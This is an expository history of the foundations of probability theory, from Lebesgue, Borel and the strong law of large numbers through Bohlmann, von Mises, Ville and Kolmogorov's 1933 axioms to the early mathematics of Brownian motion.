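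Henri Lebesgue used the new theory to define a more powerful integral, which he announced in 1901. It can handle, for example, the function on the numbers between 0 and 1 that equals 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else. The older method cuts the horizontal axis into thin strips and needs a typical height for each, which fails here because every strip contains points of both heights. Lebesgue grouped the points by height instead. The function has height 1 on a set of measure 0 and height 0 on a set of measure 1, so its integral is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. In 1905 Borel used this example to show that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being a fraction, even though that outcome is possible.

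Lebesgue's theory still concerned points on a line or in ordinary space. Johann Radon gave it a more general form in 1913, and two years later Maurice Fréchet observed that much of Radon's reasoning needs no geometry, only a set of objects of any kind, a sigma-field of its subsets and a countably additive function on them. Fréchet wanted to integrate over sets whose members are functions. Shafer and Vovk point out that nobody can spread mass or electric charge over such a set, but one can imagine spreading probability over it.

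In his preface, Kolmogorov credits Fréchet with this step. It is also the closest this history comes to a success in which the theory came first. The American mathematician Theophil Hildebrandt complained in 1917 that the known examples were trivial, since each reduced to an infinite sum or to an integral in finitely many dimensions. But Percy Daniell and Norbert Wiener supplied better examples within a few years.

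### The strong law of large numbers

By Borel's theorem of 1909, the share of heads in an endless series of tosses of a fair coin converges to one half with probability 1. Mathematicians now call this the strong law of large numbers, to distinguish it from Bernoulli's theorem. Bernoulli's theorem establishes only that, for any margin of error, the probability that the share of heads after n tosses differs from one half by more than that margin tends to zero as n grows. It concerns each n separately, whereas Borel's theorem gives the probability of a single event that involves the whole endless series.

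The difference matters because events can become ever less likely and still keep happening. In the same paper Borel considered independent trials with success probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …. He concluded that the probability of infinitely many successes is 0 if these numbers have a finite sum and 1 if their sum is infinite. The probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … tend to zero but have an infinite sum, so independent trials with these probabilities produce infinitely many successes with probability 1. Bernoulli's theorem alone therefore does not rule out that the share of heads strays from one half infinitely often.

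To state the event exactly, let A(k, n) be the event that the share of heads after n tosses is within 1/k of one half. The share converges to one half if, for every k, there is some toss m from which it stays within 1/k for good. "For every" corresponds to an intersection and "for some" to a union, so the event is

C = ⋂ₖ ⋃ₘ [A(k, m) ∩ A(k, m + 1) ∩ A(k, m + 2) ∩ …].

Each A(k, n) depends on n tosses, so we can find its probability by counting how many of the 2ⁿ equally likely sequences belong to it. C combines countably many of these events, and no finite number of tosses determines whether it occurs.

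### Why finite additivity does not fix the probability

Finite additivity alone can answer some questions about endless tosses of a fair coin. For example, if a head never comes up, the first n tosses are all tails for every n. The probability of this is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it must be zero. Finite additivity is enough here because events decided by finitely many tosses give bounds that only one value satisfies.

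Squeezing does not work for C. After any finite run of tosses, the share of heads may or may not approach one half as the tosses continue. Among the events that finitely many tosses decide, only the impossible event lies inside C and only the certain event contains it, so squeezing shows only that the probability of C is between 0 and 1.

Finite additivity in fact allows every value in that range. Choose any number p from 0 to 1. Every event that one can make by combining C with finitely decided events has the form "either C holds and A happens, or C fails and B happens", where finitely many tosses decide A and B. Give this event the probability

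p × P(A) + (1 − p) × P(B).

If A and B are the same event, the result is P(A), so every finite calculation about the coin is unchanged. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events still add. If A is certain and B is impossible, the combined event is C, and its probability is p. With p = 0, the coin is fair in every finite test, yet the share of heads converges to one half with probability 0.

Countable additivity removes this freedom. Score each head as +1 and each tail as −1, and let T be the total after n tosses, so that the share of heads differs from one half by T/2n. The average value of T⁴ is 3n² − 2n, because when T⁴ is expanded, every product in which some toss appears an odd number of times averages to zero. Since T⁴ is never negative, it can rarely be far above its average, so the probability that the share of heads differs from one half by more than ε after n tosses is at most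 3/(16ε⁴n²). For a margin of 0.1, this bound is 1,875/n².

Countable additivity implies that the probability that at least one event in an infinite sequence occurs is at most the sum of the events' probabilities. The sum of 1,875/n² over every n above 200,000 is less than 0.01, so the chance that the share of heads is ever more than 0.1 away from one half after toss 200,000 is less than 1 per cent. Starting later makes this chance as small as one likes, and the same argument works for every margin 1/k. C fails only if the share is outside some margin 1/k infinitely often. This has probability 0 for each margin, and countably many zeros add up to 0, so C has probability 1.

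### Borel's flawed proof and who repaired it

Borel's own proof was less secure. He wrote numbers between 0 and 1 in binary and treated the digits as coin tosses. For each n, he counted a "success" if the number of zeros in the first 2n digits differed from n by more than a limit that grew slightly faster than √n. He used the bell-shaped curve to get the probabilities of success. Their sum was finite, so by his earlier result there would be only finitely many successes.

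Barone and Novikoff identify two mistakes. Borel applied the earlier result, which he had derived for independent trials, to trials that overlap, since the first 2n digits are also part of every later trial. He also needed a more precise version of the bell-curve approximation than anyone had proved. The usual theorem keeps the limit at a fixed multiple of √n as n grows, but Borel let the multiple grow too. The mathematician Mark Kac later remarked of the 1909 paper that all its theorems are true but "almost all of the proofs are false".

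Lebesgue raised the objection about independence in a private letter when the paper appeared, and in 1912 Felix Bernstein published a similar criticism of another of its theorems. Borel admitted in 1914 that he had set Lebesgue's letter aside and forgotten it, because he had satisfied himself that the results were right.

Georg Faber gave a sound proof in 1910, almost by accident. He constructed a continuous, increasing function that has no slope at any number whose binary digits are not evenly split between 0 and 1 in the long run. Lebesgue had proved that such a function can lack a slope only on a set of measure zero, so these exceptional numbers have measure zero. Faber then asked whether a set has probability zero in Borel's sense exactly when its measure is zero, which suggests that careful readers of Borel did not yet equate the two.

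In his 1914 textbook on set theory, Felix Hausdorff answered the question by defining the probability that a point of a set M belongs to a subset as the measure of the subset divided by the measure of M. He called this definition "by and large arbitrary". His proof of the strong law seems to be the first valid one along the lines Borel had sketched. It uses averages of powers, as the calculation with T⁴ does, instead of the bell curve.

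### Why Borel distrusted countable additivity

Borel had invented countably additive measure and used it for probability in 1905, but he set it aside in 1909, partly because he had doubts about adding infinitely many zeros. To calculate the probability of exactly one success in an endless series of trials, he added the probabilities of that success coming on each trial, and sometimes these were all zero. Because there were infinitely many zeros, he wrote, "one cannot conclude without special care that the total probability is zero". He preferred to calculate the probability for n trials and then let n grow.

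He also disliked the continuum, the full set of real numbers. Most real numbers have no individual definition, and he could not see how anyone could choose one at random. He called sets whose members can be listed in a sequence "the sole reality that we are capable of attaining", and he hoped that his "denumerable probability" would need nothing more. Barone and Novikoff point out that he was mistaken, because there are as many infinite sequences of coin tosses as there are real numbers between 0 and 1.

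In practice Borel relied on the principle he distrusted. To find the probability of no success ever, he multiplied the probabilities of failure on each trial and took the limit. The limit equals that probability only if probabilities are continuous as events shrink, which is the condition in Axiom VI. Borel thought this step was too obvious to state.

This evidence qualifies Fréchet's statement that all the elements of the axioms had come together in 1909. Borel used countable additivity in his paper but mostly left it unstated, and the principle he presented as new was an infinite version of the multiplication rule for independent events. It took more than a decade for other people to make the role of addition explicit.

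### Steinhaus and the unit interval

By the early 1920s there seemed to some mathematicians to be two strong laws, one about the digits of real numbers and one about chance. In 1923 the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus proved that they are the same theorem. He started from a list of axioms that Wacław Sierpiński had published in 1918 to characterise Lebesgue measure. One of them says that the measure of an interval is its length. Steinhaus replaced it with three statements about endless records of a game with two outcomes:

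1. The records that begin with any given finite run form an event.
2. Two runs that differ in only one place are equally probable.
3. The set of all records has probability 1.

The rest of the list, including countable additivity, stayed the same.

Heads and tails can stand for the two outcomes. Changing one outcome at a time can turn any run of n tosses into any other. All 2ⁿ runs are therefore equally probable, and since their probabilities add up to 1, each has probability 1/2ⁿ.

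If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, we can read each record as a binary number between 0 and 1. The records that begin 0, 1 become the numbers from 1/4 to 1/2, an interval whose length, 1/4, equals their probability. Likewise, the records that share the same first n tosses correspond to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ. Countable additivity extends this match between probability and length to other intervals. For example, a record gives a number below 1/3 if it begins 00, or 0100, or 010100, and so on, and the probabilities 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … add up to 1/3. Some numbers have two binary forms, as 1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…, but we can list them in a sequence, so together they have measure zero.

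Since the remaining axioms are the same in both systems, every theorem about Lebesgue measure between 0 and 1 becomes a theorem about endless tossing of a fair coin, and vice versa. The correspondence shows that countable additivity is consistent with the ordinary probabilities of coin tossing, because Lebesgue measure is countably additive and gives those same probabilities.

In a 1930 article, Steinhaus went further and said that mathematicians had tacitly used such axioms in all classical problems, including the gambler's ruin, which asks how likely a player is to lose everything if play goes on long enough. This overstates the case, because if both players have limited capital, the probability that they are still playing after n rounds tends to zero, so finite additivity is enough to determine each player's chance of ruin, as it is for the first head. The older practice needed countable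 additivity much less than the new theorems about convergence did.

### Limits by hand

Kolmogorov's first paper on probability, which he wrote with Aleksandr Khinchin in 1925, used Steinhaus's method. It concerns infinite sums of independent random variables, each with a discrete list of possible values. Khinchin and Kolmogorov showed that such a sum converges with probability 1 if the series of the expected values and the series of the variances both converge. (The variance is the average squared distance from the expected value.)

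The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Suppose a fair coin is tossed for each term to decide its sign. Each term then has expected value 0, and the variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … have a finite sum. By the theorem, the series with random signs converges with probability 1.

Khinchin wrote the section that turns such problems into problems about length. He divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of the first variable's values, then divides each segment in proportion to the probabilities of the second variable's values, and so on without end. Each random variable becomes a function on the interval, and the probability of convergence becomes the measure of the set of points where the series converges. Shafer and Vovk say this detour was appealing because the rules for Lebesgue measure were clear, while Borel's theory of infinitely many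 trials was still murky.

Kolmogorov dropped the detour in his next paper on the subject, dated December 1926 and published in 1928. He worked directly with probabilities and assumed only finite additivity. Let W(n, N, η) be the probability that the sums yₙ, yₙ + yₙ₊₁ and so on, up to term N, all stay below η in size. This is a question about finitely many variables. Kolmogorov then defined the probability that the whole series converges as

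P = lim (η → 0) lim (n → ∞) lim (N → ∞) W(n, N, η).

The innermost limit extends the check to all later terms, the middle one moves the starting point further along the series, and the outermost shrinks the tolerance.

The paper also contains the inequality used to bound these limits. The probability that any of the sums reaches η is at most the total variance of the terms divided by η². For the series with random signs, the variances from term 10,001 onwards add up to less than 1/10,000. The sums therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching η = 0.1, however large N is. As the starting point moves later, this chance tends to zero for every η, so P = 1.

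All the difficult work is in the finite estimate, and countable additivity changes only the status of the formula. In 1928 the formula defined the probability of one particular infinite event, and another such event would have needed its own definition. Under the 1933 axioms the formula is a theorem, because convergence already has a probability, which must equal the limit by continuity. Kolmogorov was openly using Fréchet's countably additive calculus by 1931.

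Here too, the main results came before the axioms. Kendall, Batchelor and colleagues (1990), in *Andrei Nikolaevich Kolmogorov (1903-1987)*, credit the 1928 paper with a full criterion for the convergence of such series. They give 1930 as the date of a strong law for independent variables with different distributions, provided that their variances do not grow too fast. Axiom VI therefore also consolidated an existing practice, but a recent one. Only a small group of research mathematicians who proved limit theorems used it, and insurers and telephone engineers had managed without it.

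### A fair lottery over all whole numbers

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who understood probability as a person's degree of belief, argued against countable additivity in a dispute with Fréchet in 1930. The best-known example on de Finetti's side is a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each equally likely to win. If each ticket had a positive probability, enough tickets together would have a total probability above 1, so each must have probability 0. By countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is then 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, but one ticket is certain to win, so the axioms rule out such a lottery.

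Finite additivity allows one to give the even numbers probability 1/2, the multiples of ten probability 1/10 and every single number probability 0, in line with how often they occur among the first n whole numbers as n grows. In a 1927 essay, Kolmogorov listed the density of a set of whole numbers among the things that a general theory of measure should cover, so he did not require countable additivity in general. He did suggest requiring it for probability, to justify arguments about events such as the convergence of random variables.

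The usual reply to de Finetti is that no such lottery can take place. Any real procedure for drawing a number favours some numbers over others, and a lottery over the first billion numbers is enough for any practical purpose. The infinite lottery also has strange consequences. Suppose two people each draw a number independently. Whatever number the first person sees, only finitely many numbers are smaller or equal, so the other person's number is larger with probability 1. The second person can reason the same way. After looking only at their own number, each is certain that the other's is larger, although they were in identical positions before looking.

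De Finetti's supporters can answer that the difficulty of building the lottery proves little. Nobody can pick a real number between 0 and 1 with infinite precision either, yet the axioms allow that model, and in it every single number also has probability 0. The axioms treat the two cases differently because the whole numbers, unlike the real numbers, can be listed in a sequence, and it is hard to see why a reasonable person's beliefs should depend on that. The strange consequences are a stronger argument for countable additivity, because without it a probability may differ from every one of the conditional probabilities it should average. But they show only that the lottery is awkward to reason about, and finite additivity is still consistent.

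Kolmogorov did not try to refute the objection. He had no argument from frequencies for Axiom VI, and wrote that it is "almost impossible to elucidate" its empirical meaning. He described most of the events added by extending a field to a sigma-field as "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world". One such event is the convergence of the share of heads to one half, which no finite record of tosses could confirm or refute.

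Kolmogorov defended ideal events by arguing that if we use them to derive the probability of an observable event, the result cannot contradict that event's probability in the original model.

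## Attempts to axiomatise probability before Kolmogorov

On 8 August 1900, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, David Hilbert presented a list of problems. The sixth was to find axioms like those of geometry for the physical sciences in which mathematics already played an important part, above all probability and mechanics. He also wanted a rigorous treatment of the averages that physicists used in the theory of gases. About a dozen mathematicians proposed systems for probability before Kolmogorov's book appeared, and several of these systems were close to his.

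### Bohlmann's axioms for life insurance

Hilbert cited Georg Bohlmann, who taught the mathematics of life insurance at Göttingen. Bohlmann lectured to schoolteachers at Easter 1900, and in a footnote to the lectures he announced a fuller list of axioms in an encyclopaedia article on life insurance. Krengel (2025), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"*, argues that Bohlmann suggested the probability part of Hilbert's sixth problem. The evidence is circumstantial. Hilbert openly asked colleagues for problems, he cited lectures that otherwise had little to do with his own, and he had shown no earlier interest in axioms for probability. If Krengel is right, the call for axioms came from someone who worked on an established application of probability.

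In the encyclopaedia article, Bohlmann called the addition and multiplication rules axioms, whereas textbooks derived them from equally likely cases. According to *On the Contributions of Georg Bohlmann to Probability Theory* (Krengel, 2011), this made probability a function of events for the first time. The list was flawed because it required probabilities to be fractions, did not say what an event was, and used the probability of one event given another in the multiplication axiom without defining it. Hilbert taught the system in 1905 and remarked that it was not yet clear which statements were definitions and which were axioms.

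Bohlmann presented a better version in Rome in 1908. Every event has a non-negative probability, a certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. These are Kolmogorov's Axioms III, IV and V. Bohlmann also defined conditional probability by the same ratio as Kolmogorov. He defined "equally possible" as having equal probabilities, which avoids the circularity of the classical definition.

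He also gave the modern definition of independence for any number of events, and showed that checking the events in pairs is not enough. His example is an urn of 16 capsules, each containing three numbered balls, each black or white. Each numbered ball is white in 8 capsules, and any two are both white in 4, as independence requires. But all three are white in 3 capsules, whereas independence requires 2.

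The Rome paper lacked a mathematical account of events, as Bohlmann acknowledged. A joke that circulated in Göttingen around 1910 defined a probability as a number between 0 and 1 "about which nothing else is known". Krengel points out that, for finitely many events, Kolmogorov could have adopted Bohlmann's axioms and added only that an event is a set of outcomes. Kolmogorov seems not to have known Bohlmann's paper, although he had recently visited Göttingen, and he credited the definition of independence to a later book by Sergei Bernstein.

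### Laemmel, Broggi and Bernstein

Rudolf Laemmel's 1904 Zürich dissertation also treated the two classical rules as axioms. Shafer and Vovk note that he stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and did not explain independence. His version therefore does not cover drawing two aces in a row from one pack without replacement, where the first draw changes the chances for the second.

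Ugo Broggi wrote his 1907 dissertation under Hilbert. He needed only two axioms, that an event that is certain to happen has probability 1 and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. He then defined probability in the traditional way, as a ratio of numbers of cases or of Lebesgue measures, and checked that this definition satisfied the axioms. He was especially interested in whether the axioms were consistent, complete and independent of one another.

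Broggi also claimed that finite additivity implies countable additivity, which Steinhaus pointed out in 1923 is false. For an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, finite additivity ensures that the probability of their union is at least the sum of the first n probabilities, for every n. The probability of the union is therefore at least the infinite sum, but it can be larger. In the fair lottery over all whole numbers, each number has probability 0, so the sum is 0, but the union has probability 1. Broggi's own two definitions are both countably additive, so neither is a counterexample to his claim.

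Bernstein's system of 1917 starts from comparisons of how likely events are, not from numerical probabilities. Suppose that A is as likely as A′ and B is as likely as B′, that A and B are mutually exclusive, and that A′ and B′ are too. Under his first main axiom, "A or B" is then as likely as "A′ or B′". It follows that any two events made up of m out of n equally likely cases are equally likely, so their probability depends only on m/n, and we can take m/n itself as the probability.

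Under his other main axiom, once A has occurred, the new probability of any part of A depends only on the initial probabilities of that part and of A. Let A consist of m of the n cases. These m cases started with equal probabilities, so they still have them, and since A is now certain, each has probability 1/m. A part of A with k cases now has probability k/m, which is k/n divided by m/n, the usual formula for conditional probability.

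Bernstein extended the theory to infinitely many propositions, and Kolmogorov listed Bernstein's article in his bibliography. Few others could read it, because nobody translated it from Russian, and the first English summary appeared only in 1974. Bernard Koopman and Richard Cox, who worked on similar systems in the 1940s, acknowledged John Maynard Keynes but not Bernstein.

### Von Mises's collectives

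Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician, thought that probability should study random sequences as geometry studies lines and planes. In 1919 he introduced the collective, an infinite sequence of results that satisfies two axioms. For coin tosses, they are:

1. The share of heads in the first n tosses converges to a number p as n grows.
2. The share of heads converges to the same p in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule may use the number of a toss and the results before it, but not the result of the toss itself.

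In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, where 1 stands for heads, the share of heads converges to one half. But the sequence is not a collective, because a rule that selects every second toss can pick out only heads, which violates von Mises's second axiom, invariance under place selection. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain that von Mises saw this axiom as ruling out systems for beating the odds.

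The classical rules of probability follow from counting. The frequencies of mutually exclusive results add, so their limits do too. To find the probability of A given B, one keeps only the trials in which B happened. The share of these in which A also happened is the frequency of both divided by the frequency of B, so its limit is the probability of both divided by the probability of B.

The theory also derives new collectives from old ones. Von Mises, for example, cuts a sequence of tosses into groups of three and records the majority result in each group. If heads has probability 0.6, a majority of heads has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, as in the classical theory.

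Von Mises had not shown that any collectives exist. For any infinite sequence of coin tosses, some fixed list of positions contains exactly the tosses that came up heads. A rule that selects the positions on this list does not use the results of the tosses, but it selects only heads. If every conceivable rule is allowed, then no sequence with a probability between 0 and 1 is a collective. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) describes this objection and the attempts to answer it.

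Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed allowing only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few results. Von Mises rejected the idea because an algorithm can then generate a suitable sequence, and he held that a predictable sequence is not random.

In 1936 and 1937, Abraham Wald published a solution that satisfied von Mises. He allowed any countable list of selection rules. A logical system can express only countably many rules, and no application needs more than a few. Under this restriction, the existence of collectives is easy to prove. By Borel's strong law, the tosses that any one rule selects have the right limiting frequency with probability 1. Each rule therefore fails with probability 0, so the probability that at least one of the countably many rules fails is also 0. This proof uses countable additivity, but Wald also constructed collectives directly.

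For finitely many rules, the construction sorts the tosses according to which rules would select them, and makes the results in each group alternate between heads and tails. Suppose the only rule is to select every toss that follows a head. The first toss follows nothing, so it goes into the unselected group and becomes a head. The second follows a head, so it is the first of the selected group and also becomes a head. Continuing in this way gives

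1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

The selected tosses alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and so do the others, so the share of heads converges to one half in both the whole sequence and the selection. Wald handled an infinite list of rules by introducing them one at a time, at long intervals. In 1940, Alonzo Church proposed that the list consist of all computable rules.

### Ville's objection

In the sequence just constructed, tails never get ahead of heads. Jean Ville, a student of Fréchet, showed that no countable list of rules can prevent this. For every such list, there is a collective in which the share of heads converges to one half but is never below it. In the formal statement of the theorem in *Randomness* (2015), the subsequences that the rules select also have this property. Ville announced his objection in 1936 and published the full argument in his 1939 thesis.

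Fair coins do not behave like this. The probability that tails never get ahead is about 8 per cent for 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent for 10,000, and it tends to zero as the number of tosses grows. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the share of heads swings around its limit, implies that with probability 1 the share falls below one half infinitely often. Some collectives violate this law even when the list contains every computable rule, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains.

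Ville argued that a gambler can choose how much to stake as well as when to bet. A gambler who starts with one coin and stakes one coin on heads at every toss always has one coin plus the excess of heads over tails. Heads never fall behind tails in Ville's sequence, so this gambler never goes bankrupt. If the list of selection rules contains enough simple rules, the gambler's capital also grows without limit. Otherwise, the excess would keep returning to some lowest level, the next toss would be a head every time, and a rule could select those tosses. Against a fair coin, the same strategy leads to bankruptcy with probability 1. Von Mises's second axiom doesn't exclude the gambler's winnings in Ville's sequence, because it excludes only winnings that grow in proportion to the number of bets, and these grow more slowly.

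Ville proposed replacing selection rules with betting strategies, which he called martingales. He proved that for any event of probability zero, there is a strategy that never stakes more than the gambler has and wins an unbounded amount if the event happens. A single strategy can therefore exclude any one unwanted property of probability zero, which a countable list of selection rules cannot always do.

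Wald complained that critics who had attacked the theory for excluding too many sequences were now attacking it for excluding too few. He doubted that every property of infinite sequences matters as much as the convergence of frequencies. He also sketched a stronger definition that excludes sequences with any of a countable list of properties of probability zero, but Fréchet objected that it lost the simplicity of the original idea. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory.

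There is a good case for von Mises's answer. If the list contains suitable rules, every calculation about a fixed number of tosses is correct. For example, if a collective is cut into blocks of 100 tosses, then in about 8 per cent of the blocks tails never outnumber heads at any point. Insurers and physicists needed nothing more. The objection is serious only if one wants the axioms to yield all the theorems about endless sequences, as specialists in limit theorems did.

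A recent defence of von Mises, *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), also denies that Ville found a real problem, and adds that the theory does not need the second axiom because Kolmogorov's axioms follow without it. They do follow when there are finitely many possible results, but when there are infinitely many, limiting frequencies can violate Axiom VI. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, …, every number has a limiting frequency of zero, so the frequencies add up to 0 instead of the 1 that the axiom requires.

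Ville's objection came too late to influence the 1933 book, and Kolmogorov had other complaints. After visiting von Mises in Berlin in March 1931, he wrote to a friend that the account of collectives was "somewhat fluffy" and took up 100 pages. *Dispute and agreement between two pioneers of modern probability and mathematical statistics* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2023) reports that in his 1932 review of von Mises's textbook, Kolmogorov called for "pure axiomatics", questioned the book's treatment of conditional probability and pointed out that one cannot give every set of results a probability.

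An endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 contains only countably many numbers. The set of those numbers has length 0, but its frequency in the sequence is 1. Wald dealt with such cases by restricting which sets count as events.

### Slutsky, Łomnicki and Kolmogorov's first system

Evgeny Slutsky, a Russian statistician, wanted to remove chance from the mathematics. In a 1922 article, he assigned numbers called valences to cases and required only that, when a case splits into subcases, their valences add up to the valence of the original case. Classical probabilities, frequencies in a finite record and limiting frequencies are three interpretations of this calculus. Slutsky did not want to define probability as a limiting frequency, partly because the early stretches of a series of independent trials have properties that convergence does not guarantee. Ville's objection develops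 a similar idea.

Kolmogorov later credited Slutsky with being the first to correctly identify the purely mathematical part of probability theory. But Slutsky's 1922 article was in Russian, and its rule for splitting cases does not by itself give probabilities to events that involve infinitely many trials.

In a 1923 article, Antoni Łomnicki used measure theory to treat discrete and continuous probabilities together. A loaded die can be represented by six points with a line segment above each, whose length is the probability of that face. The probability of an even number is then the total length of the segments above 2, 4 and 6. For a continuous quantity, areas under a curve replace lengths. The addition rule follows in both cases. But Łomnicki's outcomes were points in a space with finitely many dimensions, which leaves out paths and infinite sequences.

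Kolmogorov drafted a more general theory in an essay dated 8 January 1927. He defined a measure as assigning non-negative numbers to some of the subsets of an arbitrary set. If the measure is defined for any two of the following three sets, two disjoint sets and their union, it is also defined for the third, and the measure of the union is the sum of the measures of the two disjoint sets.

This condition is weak so that the theory can include the density of sets of whole numbers. The even numbers have density 1/2. So does the set that contains the even numbers from 1 to 2, the odd numbers from 2 to 4, the even numbers from 4 to 8, and so on, where each range excludes its upper limit. But the numbers in both sets have no density, because their share of the whole numbers up to n keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 1/3 as n grows. The collection of sets that have a density therefore does not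 satisfy Axiom I.

In an essay published in Russian in 1929, without proofs, Kolmogorov presented probability as one application of a theory of measure. For probability, he suggested stronger conditions, including countable additivity. He also defined independence, expected values as abstract integrals, and relative probability as a ratio. Shafer and Vovk conclude that the essay already contains the mathematical core of the 1933 book. By Kolmogorov's own later account, it lacked only the general treatment of conditional probability and the theory of infinite products. In 1933, he gave the name "probability" to the abstract theory itself rather than to one application of it.

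### Fréchet, Ulam and Cantelli

By the early 1930s, several people were working on similar systems. In his Paris course of 1929–30, Fréchet took a family of events closed under complements and countable unions and assigned the events non-negative, countably additive probabilities with a total of 1. As zbMATH Open notes, he still defined a probability as a physical constant estimated from frequencies, so the axioms described something he had defined by other means.

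Stanisław Ulam announced another system of axioms, joint work with Zbigniew Łomnicki, Antoni's nephew, at the Zürich congress of 1932. It described a countably additive measure with total 1 on an abstract set. It differed from Kolmogorov's system mainly in details, such as requiring every single outcome to be an event. Ulam and Łomnicki could also combine a sequence of such spaces into a single space for independent trials.

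Francesco Cantelli published his own abstract theory in the same year. He started from a set of points with an ordinary geometric measure and called two subsets "multipliable" if the measure of their overlap is the product of their measures. He showed that much of probability theory, including Bernoulli's theorem, can be developed without mentioning chance. His theory was less general than the one in Kolmogorov's essay, which Cantelli had probably not seen.

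### Why the 1933 system succeeded

Abstract measure theory was not available until 1915, when Fréchet freed the theory from geometry. This explains the limits of earlier axiom systems, but not why mathematicians neglected Bohlmann's Rome axioms, which needed no measure theory for finite problems, or why a general system took another 18 years.

Abstract measure theory also lacked interesting examples, as Hildebrandt complained in 1917. Classical physics did not supply a useful one in infinitely many dimensions, because its laws determine a motion from its starting conditions. Probability therefore applies only to those conditions, which a finite list of numbers can describe. Wiener supplied an infinite-dimensional example in 1923 by defining probabilities for the paths of Brownian motion.

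Hildebrandt's complaint helps to explain why Fréchet's 1915 work had no immediate effect on probability, although the war also interrupted Fréchet, who spent about two and a half years at or near the front. The complaint explains later events less well. Kolmogorov's 1927 essay used digits, cubes and whole numbers as examples, not random paths, and Shafer and Vovk found no mention of Wiener's article in Kolmogorov's publications before 1934. They judge that Wiener's work played little part in what led to the 1933 book.

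The better explanation is that few people had a use for the earlier systems. Insurers could already do the calculations that Bohlmann's axioms justified. Research on limit theorems created a need for more than finite additivity, which may not determine the probability of events such as the convergence of a series. By 1932 Cantelli, Slutsky, Khinchin, Steinhaus and Kolmogorov had all proved such theorems. They needed a common basis for this work, and could test any proposed axioms against the theorems.

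Kolmogorov was also well placed to supply that basis. His work on the classical limit theorems gave him, as Shafer and Vovk put it, "the grounds and the authority to say that nothing more was needed". He wrote a short book in German for an international series, while Fréchet's longer treatise did not appear until 1937. Ulam and Łomnicki published their full article in 1934 and cited Kolmogorov for the axioms.

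## What the 1933 book added: probability over paths and conditioning on events of probability zero

The six axioms summed up work done largely by others. Kolmogorov has a stronger claim to originality for two of the constructions that his preface named as new. Chapter III uses probabilities for what happens at a few moments to construct probabilities for a whole path, such as a particle's track over an hour. Chapter V defines probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, such as a measurement being exactly 2.5.

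### Brownian motion, 1900 to 1908

The standard example of a random path is Brownian motion, the endless jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown studied it in 1827 and found it in inorganic particles too, which ruled out a life force as the cause. According to Genthon's *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (2020), the equation that describes it first appeared in finance, when Louis Bachelier, a student of Poincaré, derived it for option prices in 1900. Albert Einstein derived the equation independently in 1905, according to *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes* (2018).

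Einstein wanted to test whether heat is the motion of molecules. If it is, molecules should push around particles large enough to see under a microscope, and he could calculate how far. He wrote that he did not know whether this was what others called Brownian motion.

Let f(x, t) be the density of particles at position x along a line at time t. In a short interval τ each particle moves a random distance Δ, independently of its earlier movements and with left and right equally likely. The density at x after the interval is then the average of the earlier densities at x + Δ. When one expands this average in powers of Δ, the first-order term cancels because left and right balance. The second-order term gives

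∂f/∂t = D ∂²f/∂x², where D is the average of Δ² divided by 2τ.

Physicists already knew this as the diffusion equation. After time t, particles that start together are normally distributed with variance 2Dt, so the typical displacement grows with the square root of time. Einstein calculated the diffusion coefficient D from the temperature, the liquid's viscosity and the particle's size. For a particle about one micrometre across, he predicted a displacement of 0.8 micrometres in one second, which implies 1.6 micrometres in four seconds.

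The first attempts to measure this quantity failed. In 1906 Theodor Svedberg thought that the particles oscillated, used the size of the supposed oscillations as Einstein's displacement, and got results six or seven times too large. Victor Henri understood the formula and photographed particles every twentieth of a second, but in May 1908 he reported results four times too large, and nobody found out why. That November Joseph Chaudesaigues, who worked in Jean Perrin's laboratory, confirmed the formula with particles of uniform size.

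Einstein's theory came before the measurements, but he built it with the existing probability calculus. The theory concerns only where a particle is at separate moments, so neither he nor the experimenters needed probabilities for whole paths.

The formula implies that a particle's average speed over a time t, which is its displacement divided by t, is proportional to 1/√t and so grows without limit as the interval shrinks. Einstein explained in 1907 that any speed an experimenter measured would depend on how long the measurement lasted. Perrin compared the particles' tracks to the curves without tangents that mathematicians had constructed.

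### Daniell and Wiener

Perrin's comparison interested the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1919 his colleague Isaac Barnett had suggested that he study probability where the random outcome is a curve instead of a point. Wiener tried turbulence first, found it too hard, and turned to Brownian motion.

He took his main tool from Percy Daniell, an English mathematician in Houston. Daniell's theory of integration, published from 1918 to 1920, starts from the known averages of simple functions instead of the sizes of sets, and extends them to more complicated functions by taking limits. In 1921 Daniell applied the theory to a particle whose successive tiny movements are independent and normally distributed. Shafer and Vovk consider this the first rigorous treatment of the model that Bachelier and Einstein had used. Daniell seems not to have known of Bachelier's and Einstein's work, and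 nobody noticed his article until Stephen Stigler found it in 1973.

Wiener's outcomes are paths that start at zero and run from time 0 to time 1. In suitable units, the change in position over any time interval has variance equal to the interval's length. Wiener began with quantities that depend on a path's position at finitely many times, because he could compute their averages with ordinary integrals. For example, the square of the position at time 1/2 averages 1/2, and the product of the positions at times 1/4 and 3/4 averages 1/4.

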